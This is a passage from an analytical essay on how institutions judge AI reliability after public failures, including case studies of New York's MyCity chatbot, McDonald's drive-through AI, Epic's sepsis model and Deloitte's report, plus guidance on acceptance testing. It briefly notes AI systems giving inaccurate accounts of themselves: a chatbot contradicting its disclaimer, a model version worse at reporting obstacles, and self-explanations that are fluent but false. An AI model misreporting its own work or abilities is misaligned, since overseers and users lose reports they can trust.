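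A statistics office, regulator or university would have less of a stake in the answer. The IDC survey included government and education workers, but the headline figures combine their answers with those from banks and insurers, whose managers face different pressures. The surveys' reported results also don't separate people who had seen viral failures from people who hadn't. They can show that gaffes haven't produced general distrust among executives, but the averages could easily hide a smaller effect, or a large one confined to public agencies.

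### Low expectations of AI

People can trust today's AI and still expect little of next year's. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were the main exception, and they were only slightly too optimistic.

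Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed on when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems, and their median estimate was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

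Todd's article doesn't show that the strawberry screenshots affected the researchers' estimates, though the researchers gave them four months after the screenshots spread, and someone who has just watched a chatbot miscount letters may well put a proof of a famous conjecture decades away. The article gives other reasons for Todd's own errors. It wasn't clear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated how quickly benchmark scores rise on a steady trend, where going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Finally, Todd expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

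By the end of 2025, Todd had corrected the first two of these mistakes and was forecasting more accurately. Anyone could make them without having seen a silly AI answer. Most forecasters also expected, correctly, that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output. Contempt for AI caused by viral errors could also have led to that expectation, so its accuracy doesn't show that those errors had no influence.

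de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, offers one hint that the strawberry error stays in the minds of skilled forecasters. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In August 2026, the article withdraws that view and lists signs of progress, including that models "can count the number of *r*'s in 'strawberry.'" The reference is partly a joke, and the article relies much more on forecasting results and on AI's solutions to open mathematical problems. De Neufville also works with a company that makes AI forecasting software. It is an anecdote about what one well-informed person remembers, and says little about what caused the earlier doubts.

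### Testing real decision-makers

To test directly whether gaffes sway institutions, researchers would need to show one to a random half of a group of real decision-makers and compare the two halves' choices. None of these surveys did that, nor did the experiments with mathematics problems, Dewey, diagrams or forecasts. The 70 national security professionals whom Logg and colleagues tested were the closest to real officials, but they received advice without first seeing the algorithm make a mistake.

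Such an experiment would need many officials, who are busy people. Suppose 60% of officials would approve a tool based on its test results, and a gaffe would reduce this to 50%. Researchers would need nearly 400 officials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With only 70 officials in total, they would have the same chance only if the drop were about 33 points.

GoTo's sample of 1,250 IT decision-makers would have been more than large enough for an experiment, as would the samples in SAS's surveys. Adding a screenshot of an AI gaffe to half of the questionnaires would cost almost nothing. The researchers would need a fresh example, because most of the other half would already know about the strawberry error. They would also need a group that sees an equally serious but dull mistake, to separate the effect of absurdity from the effect of learning that the tool can fail.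 Recording whether respondents then agreed to pay for a trial would also help, since approving an imaginary purchase commits no money.

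## What do procurement histories show?

Without an experiment on real officials, the closest evidence is what institutions have done when a system they were using failed in public. Such histories show who knew what and what reasons people gave, but not what would have happened without the embarrassment. The four cases below involve a city's chatbot, a restaurant chain's order-taker, a hospital warning system and a consulting firm's report. To judge whether each institution trusted the system too much or too little, we need to know how the failure came to light, whether anyone had measured an error rate, who decided what to do and why, and what the alternative was.

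### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023, Mayor Eric Adams of New York announced a chatbot that would answer business owners' questions about city rules. *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2023) promised "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages, including advice on complying with regulations and avoiding fines. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service and was part of MyCity, a project to bring the city's services together on one website.

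The same announcement introduced a plan for using AI responsibly. The city was going to develop standards for buying AI tools and a framework for deciding whether a tool suited a job. The city acknowledged that AI can give inaccurate results. It therefore released the chatbot to the public before it had the framework that might have helped it decide whether the chatbot was ready.

Officials and business groups praised the new website mainly for its convenience. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, called it a "game-changer", and Andrew Rigie, who leads a restaurant association, welcomed a "one-stop shop". The announcement describes the chatbot in some detail but gives no accuracy rate.

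Kim was still confident at a panel discussion in March 2024. *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior*, an article by the technology news site The Markup that drew on a recording of the panel, quotes him as saying the chatbot had "garnered trust". He also alluded to an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about bereavement refunds had led to a lawsuit. "That can't happen to government," he said. Kim had another institution's public failure in mind and still didn't seem to doubt his own chatbot. One official's remarks prove little, but if famous failures made officials distrust AI in general, that distrust should have shown on an occasion like this.

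### What the reporters found

Later that month, The Markup published its own tests of the chatbot in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot* (2024). The chatbot said that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that restaurants could refuse cash, and that employers could take their workers' tips and didn't have to tell staff about schedule changes. All of this was wrong, apart from narrow exceptions. The chatbot also suggested that funeral homes could conceal their prices, which federal rules forbid. When Rosalind Black, the housing director at a legal aid organisation, then tried it herself, it said a landlord could legally lock out a tenant.

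These errors aren't quite vivid trivial failures, since a child wouldn't know whether New York restaurants have to accept cash. But a city employee who advises businesses would find the questions easy, and Black said the housing errors concerned fundamental pillars of housing policy. The chatbot also made these errors in the job the city had given it, so observers didn't have to guess whether its legal advice was affected, as they would if they had seen it miscount letters.

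The Markup didn't choose its questions at random, and its article doesn't say how many it tried, so the wrong answers it reported may not be representative. But when ten staff members separately asked whether buildings had to accept housing vouchers, all ten got the wrong answer, although a reporter had once received the right one. A chatbot that was right half the time would get all ten wrong in about one of every 1,000 sets of ten (0.5¹⁰). The voucher error was clearly not due to chance, but these tests don't establish an error rate for all the questions that business owners ask.

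Rigie, who had welcomed the website at its launch, told The Markup that a business owner had alerted him to inaccuracies and that he had seen errors himself. He commended the city for trying to help and asked it to fix the chatbot as soon as possible. His reaction seems well calibrated because he lowered his opinion of this tool on this task without concluding that AI was useless to small businesses.

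### The decision to leave it online

The city kept the chatbot on its website (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*, Associated Press). Mayor Adams defended the decision at a press conference on 2 April (NYC Mayor's Office, 2024, *Transcript*). When a reporter asked why the chatbot was still available if it was "so wrong", he replied that it was "wrong in some areas, and we've got to fix it". He argued that developers can't find every fault in a laboratory, and that the journalists had done what the city wanted by testing the chatbot.

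Ingrid Lewis-Martin, the mayor's chief adviser, compared the chatbot to MapQuest, an online map service that used to give drivers wrong turns and later became very good. Deputy Mayor Maria Torres-Springer said the chatbot was a pilot and that the website warned people not to rely on it for legal advice. Another deputy mayor, Fabien Levy, said many of the questions in the story had nothing to do with small businesses.

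Adams was right that some faults only appear in real use, but the city could have tested the chatbot before launch on 50 questions with known answers, such as whether restaurants must accept cash. A pilot also needs a result that would end it. Adams accepted that what the city learned might justify taking the tool down altogether, but he didn't give an error rate at which that would happen.

Levy's objection resembles the argument that people only ask chatbots silly questions to get silly answers. It may apply to some of the silly questions readers tried after the story came out, but not to The Markup's main examples. When the reporter asked whether informing staff about schedule changes was a small business question, Adams agreed that it was.

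The city also changed the warning on the chatbot's page, which had mentioned that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The new warning called it "a beta product" and told users to double-check its information and not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, and it answered yes, which was the only error in the story that a reader could recognise without knowing any law.

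A warning like this makes the tool safer but less useful. At launch, the city had offered help with avoiding fines. Now a careful restaurant owner had to check each answer on the city's web pages, where they would have looked without a chatbot. Links to the right page would still have saved some time, but The Markup found the chatbot often didn't provide any.

### A review without a rate

In September 2024, Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, told a council hearing that the city had upgraded the chatbot that summer from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a more capable model. Citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* has a transcript of the exchange. Fraser said the city had reviewed every time someone asked one of the questions in the reported cases, and that problems outside those cases were rare.

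This is the first sign of anyone at the city trying to put the failures in proportion, but a small number of errors can still mean a high error rate. If only 12 members of the public had ever asked about housing vouchers and the chatbot had misinformed 10 of them, it would have been wrong 83% of the time on that question. The review would also have missed errors on questions that no journalist had reported. Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez said at the hearing that people had received inaccurate answers to basic business questions as recently as the week before.

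In March 2025, a year after the embarrassing story, New York City expanded the chatbot to cover the material used by 311, its general information service. The city was then relying on the chatbot for more kinds of questions than before.

### The comptroller's audit

The most detailed evidence on the chatbot's performance comes from the *Audit Report* (2025) on the MyCity system, published on 30 December by the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog. The audit covered the whole MyCity project, which had cost more than $100 million. The auditors tested the chatbot themselves and examined reports from the Office of Technology and Innovation, the agency that ran it.

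The auditors found that small changes in wording could determine whether the chatbot answered a question. They got no useful information when they asked about a summer camp for a "kid 5 year old", but a detailed answer when they wrote "5 year old kid". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also affected responses. When they asked where a restaurant could put its rubbish, the chatbot first gave a stock reply that it had no information, then answered the identical question in detail. The comptroller points out that such inconsistency could be a particular problem for people with learning disabilities or whose first language isn't English.

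In its reply, published with the New York City Comptroller's audit, the agency complained of "isolated examples without proportional context". This is the standard complaint about viral screenshots, and it is partly fair, because the auditors acknowledge that their test results can't be generalized to all the chatbot's answers. But the agency's own report for August 2025 had recorded no inconsistent responses, and one example is enough to show that such a count is wrong.

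The two sides also disagreed about figures from the same reports. The agency said the chatbot was consistently more than 95% accurate. According to the comptroller, the agency had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded instead of the number of questions people had asked, and the correct range for August was 84.8% to 92.7%. Users asked about 1,100 questions a month that summer. By the comptroller's figures, between about 80 and 170 of them would have gone without an accurate answer each month, compared with at most 55 by the agency's. The lower accuracy figures seem to count every unrecorded question as a failure, which may be too harsh. But neither calculation counts answers the agency had labelled "Room for Improvement".

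User feedback produced an even wider gap. In July and August, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The comptroller reports 71% negative feedback, while the agency divided by all responses and got about 2.25%. The 71% figure would describe all users only if those who rated answers were typical, and annoyed people are probably more likely to leave a rating. The 2.25% figure would be accurate only if everyone who left no rating was satisfied. The feedback therefore can't establish how well the chatbot was working.

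The chatbot's failure to answer questions had become a separate problem. The agency reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have been able to answer and found that it had left 23 unanswered, including one about who the current mayor was. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that, after the first story, the city improved some answers but appeared to limit the kinds of question the chatbot would take. Giving no answer is much better than giving illegal advice, but it can make an accuracy rate misleading.

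Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right. Its developer then makes it refuse 20 questions, 16 of which it would have got wrong. It now gets 76 of the other 80 right, so its accuracy on answered questions rises from 80% to 95%, even though it gives four fewer correct answers. The audit doesn't make clear how the agency counted refusals, so this may or may not have happened in New York. But the example shows why a buyer needs to know the number of questions asked as well as the accuracy rate.

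The comptroller recommended structured testing to find the chatbot's flaws. The agency replied that it already did this, but the record of its 2023 testing was a one-page summary. The auditors couldn't tell from the summary whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers. More than two years after the launch, the city still had no published evidence that the chatbot had been ready for the public.

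### Why the city finally removed it

Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, took office in January 2026 and faced a $12 billion budget gap. When reporters pressed him that month on what he might cut, he singled out the chatbot. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. His spokesperson, Dora Pekec, told The Markup that a member of the transition team had seen the press reports and brought them to the mayor to suggest a possible saving. By 4 February the chatbot had been removed, and its page carried a notice that the beta test had ended.

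This is good evidence that a publicised failure can influence a decision at the top of a large institution, because the mayor's own office described the connection. The money alone doesn't explain the decision well, since half a million dollars is about 0.004% of the $12 billion gap, and Mamdani said it couldn't close that gap. He presented it as an example of how the previous administration had spent money. An obscure item of the same size would have been a much less useful example, so the chatbot's fame is probably part of why it came first.

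However, the failure had this effect only after 22 months and a change of mayor. Adams, who had launched the chatbot, kept it and let it grow. Removing it would have meant accepting blame for the launch, whereas his successor, Mamdani, could remove it and blame him.

The evidence is mixed on whether the removal was an overreaction. "Functionally unusable" is harsher than either side's accuracy figures support, and the original press reports described the GPT-3.5 version, which the city had replaced in 2024. But the December audit had found the newer version still unreliable in some ways, and half a million dollars was a lot for the amount of use the tool got. If the summer of 2025 was typical, people asked it roughly 30,000 questions over its lifetime, at about $17 each, though usage may have been quite different in other months.

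Nobody published a comparison of the tool with the city's existing web pages and 311 service, so we can't be sure that removing it was right, but there is little sign that New York lost a good tool because people laughed at it. The city's clearer mistake was trusting the system too much. It used the system to give the public legal information without showing that it could answer basic questions, and kept it after reporters had shown that it often couldn't.

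The new administration doesn't seem to have turned against AI in general either. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), published several months after the removal, reports that the city appears to be largely continuing its existing uses of AI.

### McDonald's and its order-taker

McDonald's also removed an AI system after public failures, but gave much less explanation. The company partnered with IBM in October 2021 to test automated order-taking in drive-through lanes, according to Nation's Restaurant News' *McDonald's is ending its AI drive-thru test with IBM*, and the test eventually covered more than 100 restaurants. ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* reports that the system received scores of complaints and that many customers documented its misunderstandings on social media. These errors fit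 the definition of a vivid trivial failure better than New York's do, because anyone can tell when a machine gets a burger order wrong.

In June 2024, McDonald's told its franchise owners that it would switch off its AI drive-through assistant by 26 July. Mason Smoot, the chief restaurant officer for the United States, wrote the message, which the trade publication Restaurant Business (2024) obtained. He mentioned "successes to date" and an opportunity to explore voice ordering "more broadly", and said the company would decide on a future voice-ordering system by the end of the year. Silicon UK's *McDonald's Ends Its AI Drive-Through Assistant Experiment* notes that McDonald's gave no public reason for ending the test.

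McDonald's may have dropped IBM's drive-thru AI for reasons other than the viral clips, even though the clips came first and were widely known. The headline of Morris (2024), *McDonald's just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead*, suggests that the company had given up on the technology, but the message to franchise owners reads more like a change of supplier. Cost, the terms of the IBM contract, a better offer from another company or a high error rate could all have led to the same message.

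The only accuracy figure from McDonald's predates the IBM partnership. In June 2021, NBC Bay Area reported that the chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, had said order accuracy was about 85% at ten Chicago restaurants and that staff had to take about a fifth of the orders. If the later system was no better, the company had a good reason to drop it. But the system may have improved a great deal over the next three years.

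The clips don't help fill this gap, because even a highly accurate system in more than 100 restaurants would make plenty of mistakes for customers to film.

Human staff make mistakes too, so the accuracy of voice AI should be compared with theirs. Intouch Insight, which studied drive-through restaurants, reports that orders were 95% accurate when its shoppers believed they were talking to an AI, compared with 89% overall. On those figures, a chain that replaced voice AI with staff could be making its service worse. But the study relied on what shoppers believed, and neither figure is from the IBM test. A system would have been better than the overall average at 95% accuracy, but worse at 85%.

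Other chains continued with voice systems. ABC News reported that Wendy's was working with Google on one at the time and White Castle was planning one for more than 100 restaurants. Popeyes had just introduced one in Britain after a pilot that it said was 97% accurate. These companies must have known about the McDonald's clips, which were bad publicity for the kind of product they were buying. Either they thought the problem was specific to the IBM system, or they thought the expected savings were worth the risk of embarrassing videos.

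### A sepsis warning that few people could check

The third case involved no viral failure, and hospitals trusted the product too much from the start. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, sold hospitals a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it before outsiders published a large test of how well it worked.

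Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published such a test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they used, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but only 12% of those involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or about two-thirds.

The study also compared the model with doctors and nurses noticing sepsis themselves. Only 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of the sepsis cases, had both triggered an alert and not received antibiotics in time. Those are the patients the model could have helped most. A hospital might still think that worth thousands of alerts, but it would need to know the numbers to decide.

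Epic objected that hospitals have to adjust the model to their own patients before using it, and one health system's results don't necessarily apply everywhere. But this is a reason for hospitals to test the model locally rather than adopt it based on the company's figures.

A missed sepsis case doesn't look absurd, because the patient was already ill and the model's warning is only a number. Nobody can tell from one case whether the model is bad or the miss was bad luck. If the model had occasionally made obviously absurd errors, hospitals might have examined it sooner. Complacency is a plausible reason why many didn't, but they may also have assumed that an established supplier had already checked the model.

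### Deloitte's false references

In the fourth case, the buyer commissioned a report rather than an AI system. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

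Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, the Associated Press reported in October 2025. A corrected version disclosed that the firm had used a language model. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

It took a specialist to find the fake references, though they were easy to ridicule afterwards. One attributed a non-existent book to a law professor whose real work Rudge knew. To most readers, including the department's staff, it would have looked like any other entry in the list.

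The errors were much better evidence about Deloitte's checks than about the language model. All language models sometimes invent sources, so the mistake is little help in judging which model is best. But a firm that doesn't look up every reference before publication may quite often let several fake ones through, which would almost never happen at a firm that does. If nobody had checked the references, the department had reason to worry about other parts of the report too.

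The partial refund doesn't look like an overreaction. The department kept the corrected report and its recommendations, and recovered part of the price because the original work had fallen short. It had earlier misjudged how well the firm checked its work. The original report didn't disclose the use of AI, so a reader had no particular reason to look for invented sources.

### Comparing the cases

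| Case | How the failure became known | Published error rate | Decision and stated reason | Alternative | Likely misjudgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyCity chatbot | Reporters' tests | None at launch; in 2025 the agency claimed over 95% accuracy, while the comptroller calculated 84.8% to 92.7% for August | New mayor removed it as unusable and a waste of money | City web pages and 311 | Overtrust at launch and afterwards |
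| McDonald's order-taker | Customers' complaints and clips | None for the IBM test; about 85% accuracy in an earlier one | Company ended the test to explore other options | Restaurant staff or another supplier | Unknown |
| Epic sepsis model | Study by outside researchers | Missed 67% of sepsis cases in that study | Hospitals adopted it to detect sepsis earlier | Doctors' and nurses' own judgment | Overtrust |
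| Deloitte report | A specialist reader | None | Department accepted a correction and a partial refund | A report with checked references | Overtrust in the firm's checks |

None of the four cases shows an institution dropping a tool over a gaffe even though its measured performance was as good as the alternative's. Such a case would be the strongest evidence that trivial failures mislead institutions. The McDonald's case comes closest, and it might qualify if the company released figures on how often the IBM system and human staff got orders wrong in the same restaurants, preferably at the same times of day. The company would also have to show that it dropped the system because of the clips, rather than the cost or the contract.

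The MyCity case does connect publicity to a decision, but the publicity was about serious errors in the chatbot's main job. The Epic and Deloitte failures came to light because someone with expert knowledge investigated or happened to read closely. On this evidence, institutions appear more likely to trust a system before anyone has checked it than to abandon a good one because people are mocking it.

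That impression could easily come from how such cases reach the public. When an institution trusts a bad system, journalists and auditors can find the wrong answers, injured customers or false references that result. When a purchasing committee rejects a good system because a member has seen a funny screenshot, there is no system to test and nobody to complain. Suppose 100 institutions make each mistake, and reporters uncover 20 of the first kind and one of the second. Published cases would then make overtrust look 20 times as common as wrongful rejection.

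Public bodies are also easier to study than companies. New York left a press conference transcript, council testimony and an audit with the agency's reply, while McDonald's left a short message to its franchise owners. Buyers who test a tool properly, find it inadequate and quietly choose another rarely make the news. To learn how often gaffes lead buyers to reject good tools, researchers would need records of purchases that never happened, such as committee minutes and rejected bids, and test results for the rejected products.

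## How can an institution judge reliability without being misled by a vivid failure?

An institution that hears about an embarrassing AI failure should find out whether its own tool has the same weakness, and whether that weakness affects the work it uses the tool for. It also needs a measured error rate for that work, because otherwise that failure may be the only evidence its officials have.

### After a screenshot spreads

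Suppose a city licensing office uses an AI assistant to draft letters to applicants. A screenshot spreads of a chatbot with the same model miscounting the letters in a word, and the head of the office asks whether to switch the assistant off.

Staff should first try to reproduce the error on the version they use, with the office's usual instructions and documents. The public chatbot may have different instructions or a newer model. The screenshot may also be fake, as Google said of many screenshots of AI Overviews. Staff should write down the model version, the exact question and the date so that a colleague can repeat the test.

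They should then ask the question about 20 times, each time in a new conversation. If they ask only once, they have a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens one time in ten. Asking 20 times lowers that chance to 12%.

The next step is to vary the wording, because the developer may have fixed only the famous version. Some variants should have a different right answer, because an assistant that has learned to reply "three" will pass if staff ask only about words with three Rs.

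Staff can look for the cause of a failure by changing one thing at a time. If a wrong count becomes right when the assistant writes a short program, the assistant probably has trouble handling individual characters. If a false statement disappears when staff remove a document from the files it searches, that document is the likely source. If bad advice improves when they spell out an unstated condition, the assistant had probably overlooked it. Asking the assistant why it failed is much less useful because its explanation may be fluent but false.

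The office can then list which of its tasks could fail for the same reason. A weakness in handling characters could affect copying licence numbers or keeping text within a form's 500-character limit, but it has little to do with explaining the rules on street noise. Making this list is a practical way to estimate the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule.

Finally, staff should test the tasks on the list. They could have the assistant redraft 300 old letters and use ordinary software to compare each licence number with the official record. If some numbers are wrong, the office can have that software insert the numbers and keep using the assistant for the rest of the letter. If all the numbers are correct, the head of the office can cite the result when journalists ask why the office still uses the assistant.

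Staff won't always find the cause of a failure, but they can still test the tasks that each plausible cause would affect, starting with those where an error would do the most harm. When the public failure occurred in a task the institution itself uses the AI for, as with the MyCity chatbot's legal advice, staff can test that task directly. They should probably stop using the AI for it during testing if wrong answers could hurt someone.

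### A test on the institution's own work

This procedure checks for only one weakness. To learn how often a tool fails overall, an institution needs an acceptance test, which is a trial on its own tasks that the tool must pass before the institution buys or deploys it.

The test tasks should be a random sample of real work, such as last year's enquiries, including the dull ones. A supplier may choose tasks that suit the product, while a sceptical employee may choose only tasks likely to make it fail. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) similarly criticises choosing models by their scores on general benchmarks, because a firm that needs help with credit decisions cares about regulatory language, not multiple-choice questions on astronomy.

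The institution should also decide what counts as a failure before it sees any results. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports failure rates under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds cases where the model should have refused but didn't, and the broadest adds gibberish. A supplier and a buyer who use different definitions could report very different rates from the same test.

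The pass mark should come first too. In a test of AI systems on clinical cases, *READY or Not* (2026) sets its thresholds on one group of cases and freezes them before running the systems on 375 others. Each system handles the cases where its score is above a threshold, and people review the rest. The overall success rate is then

share handled by AI × AI success rate + share reviewed × success rate after review

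If the AI handles 250 of the 375 cases with 98% success, and human reviewers get 95% of the other 125 right, the overall success rate is 97%. But the 95% is an assumption. A buyer should measure the reviewers' actual rate, because people who check a usually reliable machine often miss its errors.

A random sample may contain very few unusual cases. The institution can deliberately test more of them and then correct for the oversampling, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends for safety-related systems. Suppose a tool makes 2 errors on 200 routine enquiries and 10 errors on 100 unusual ones. Its raw error rate is 12 out of 300, or 4%. If only a tenth of real enquiries are unusual, weighting each group's error rate by its share of real enquiries gives an expected rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%.

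### What 300 clean trials show

If a tool gets through *n* randomly chosen tasks without a failure, its error rate is probably low but may not be zero. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), on software that reads financial documents, gives the exact upper limit *U* with 95% confidence:

(1 − *U*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 tasks, *U* is 0.99%. A tool with a true error rate of 1% would complete 300 tasks without a failure only about 5% of the time, so a run with no failures is good evidence that the rate is lower. To lower *U* to 0.1%, the buyer would need about 2,995 tasks without a failure.

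When no events occur in *n* trials, medical researchers use the rule of three to estimate the 95% upper limit on the event rate as about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of treatments, adds that anyone who reads "zero events" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same applies to AI. A tired reader who notices no mistakes in 300 summaries may have missed some, so the summaries can't be counted as 300 error-free trials.

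One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.99% to 1.57%, even though the observed rate is only 0.33%. With one failure, the buyer needs 473 trials in total to get the limit below 1%.

Planning 300 trials and adding another 173 only if one fails makes the test easier to pass, because a tool that fails the first test gets a second chance. A tool with a true error rate of 1% would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Dismissing the failure as a fluke and starting again would be worse. Buyers who want to check results as they go need a method designed for that. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes one that stays valid however often the tester checks the results. It estimates an upper limit on the chance that the next task will reveal a kind of failure not yet seen, and testing stops when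 this limit falls below a level set in advance.

The 300-trial test can also reject good tools. A tool that fails once in 500 tasks is well within the 1% target, but it has only a 55% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. Planning 473 trials from the start and allowing one failure raises that chance to 76%, with the same protection against accepting a tool that fails 1% of the time. An institution that can run the extra trials is therefore less likely to reject a good tool because of one unlucky answer.

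These figures assume 300 separate tasks. Asking 30 questions ten times each shows how consistent the tool is on those 30, but covers far less of the institution's work. The limit also applies only to tasks like those in the sample. If the tool makes no errors on English enquiries, for example, that is little evidence of how well it handles enquiries in Spanish.

### Harm and the current alternative

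A 1% limit can be too strict. In the housing office imagined earlier, staff got 5% of answers wrong and a chatbot would have got 3% wrong. The chatbot would have about a one in 10,000 chance of answering 300 questions without an error, so an office that required an error-free run would almost certainly reject a tool that was more accurate than its staff.

The office should instead give the same questions to staff and to the chatbot, and have experts mark the answers without knowing which is which. Suppose that on 500 questions, only the staff are wrong on 20, only the chatbot on 10, and both on 5. The staff's error rate is then 5% and the chatbot's is 3%, as expected. But if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would give the chatbot a lead at least this large about 5% of the time, so even 500 questions provide only fairly good evidence of a difference this size.

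If some errors do far more harm than others, an institution needs to consider their severity as well as their number. *Evaluation Blindness* proposes a "failure budget", the largest weighted number of failures an institution will accept per 1,000 requests for a particular use. A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5.

Suppose the staff make 50 errors per 1,000 answers, all minor, such as giving an old phone number. Their weighted total is 50 × 0.5 = 25. The chatbot makes only 30 errors per 1,000 answers, but eight are critical, such as telling a tenant that they have no right to appeal. Its weighted total is 22 × 0.5 + 8 × 3 = 35, so the staff do better by this measure.

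These weights look too low on critical errors for many public services. One critical error counts as much as six minor ones, but most people would accept far more than six wrong phone numbers to prevent one wrongful eviction. The institution should choose its own weights before the test, ideally with people whom the errors would harm.

### New versions

A test result applies to the version tested. A developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and the new model may be better overall but worse at the buyer's task. In two of OpenAI's tests, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than its predecessor at reporting obstacles. Changing the instructions or the documents that a tool searches can matter as much as changing the model.

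Retesting a new version of an AI system takes less work than the first test if the institution has kept its questions and marked answers. For a task with a fixed set of answers, such as sorting applications into categories, software can find the cases where the old and new versions disagree. If they agree on 280 of 300 cases, staff need to examine only the other 20. Letters take longer to check because the two versions will word nearly every letter differently.

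Each retest should include some new cases. If staff adjust the instructions until the tool passes the old cases, the score will rise even if the tool is no better at anything else. A buyer can also ask for a contract that requires the vendor to give notice before changing the model and lets the buyer keep the old version until the retest is finished. Without notice, the buyer may not learn of a change until users complain.

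### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Some errors only appear in real use, so an institution may want to limit the harm they can do while it collects more evidence. Utah is trying this with an AI system that prescribes acne treatment. Bruce (2026) reported the approval in October in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, for the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review. The company, Nolla Health, examines a patient's questionnaire answers and face scan, then may issue a prescription without an office visit.

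The pilot has three stages, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a human.

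To move to the next stage, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the system must not have missed any "hard stops", the rules that block patients such as minors and pregnant women. The company can propose benchmarks, but the state must approve them. A severe adverse event at any point returns the system to full physician review.

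This last rule is a good way to handle an alarming failure. The state chose its response before anything went wrong, when nobody was under pressure to look tough or defend the product. The response is also reversible, since the system loses its independence for a while after a bad event, but the event doesn't by itself end the pilot.

If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%. The absence of serious adverse events in the first stage is weak evidence about the AI, because two physicians should have caught any dangerous prescriptions. If only ten of the patients should have triggered a hard stop, and the system caught all ten, it could still be missing up to 26% of such cases. Utah says it wants evidence from "hundreds of cases", which would help, but the number of cases that test the hard stops matters more than the total.

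The monthly sample will also usually miss rare mistakes. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and a physician reads 100 of them, a mistake that affects one prescription in 1,000 will appear in the sample in only about 10% of months. Reviewing every reported side effect partly makes up for this, but it can't catch a useless prescription that does no visible harm.

Utah reduces the possible harm mainly by restricting what the system can do. The system may prescribe only low-risk topical treatments, not oral drugs such as isotretinoin. The contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months, bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm, and says that the state does not endorse the product.

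An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, shows how slowly such a scheme can move. After about three months it was still in its first phase, with a medical practitioner authorising every request. The state's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents but said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about performance and there was not yet robust evidence of benefits.

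The Doctronic pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state later required 250 for each group of medications. Under the old rule, the system could have qualified to renew antidepressants almost entirely on its record with blood pressure pills. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, written for drug-safety specialists, similarly applies the rule of three to each subgroup of patients. If a medication group had 250 prescriptions without an error, the upper limit on its error rate would be about 1.2%.

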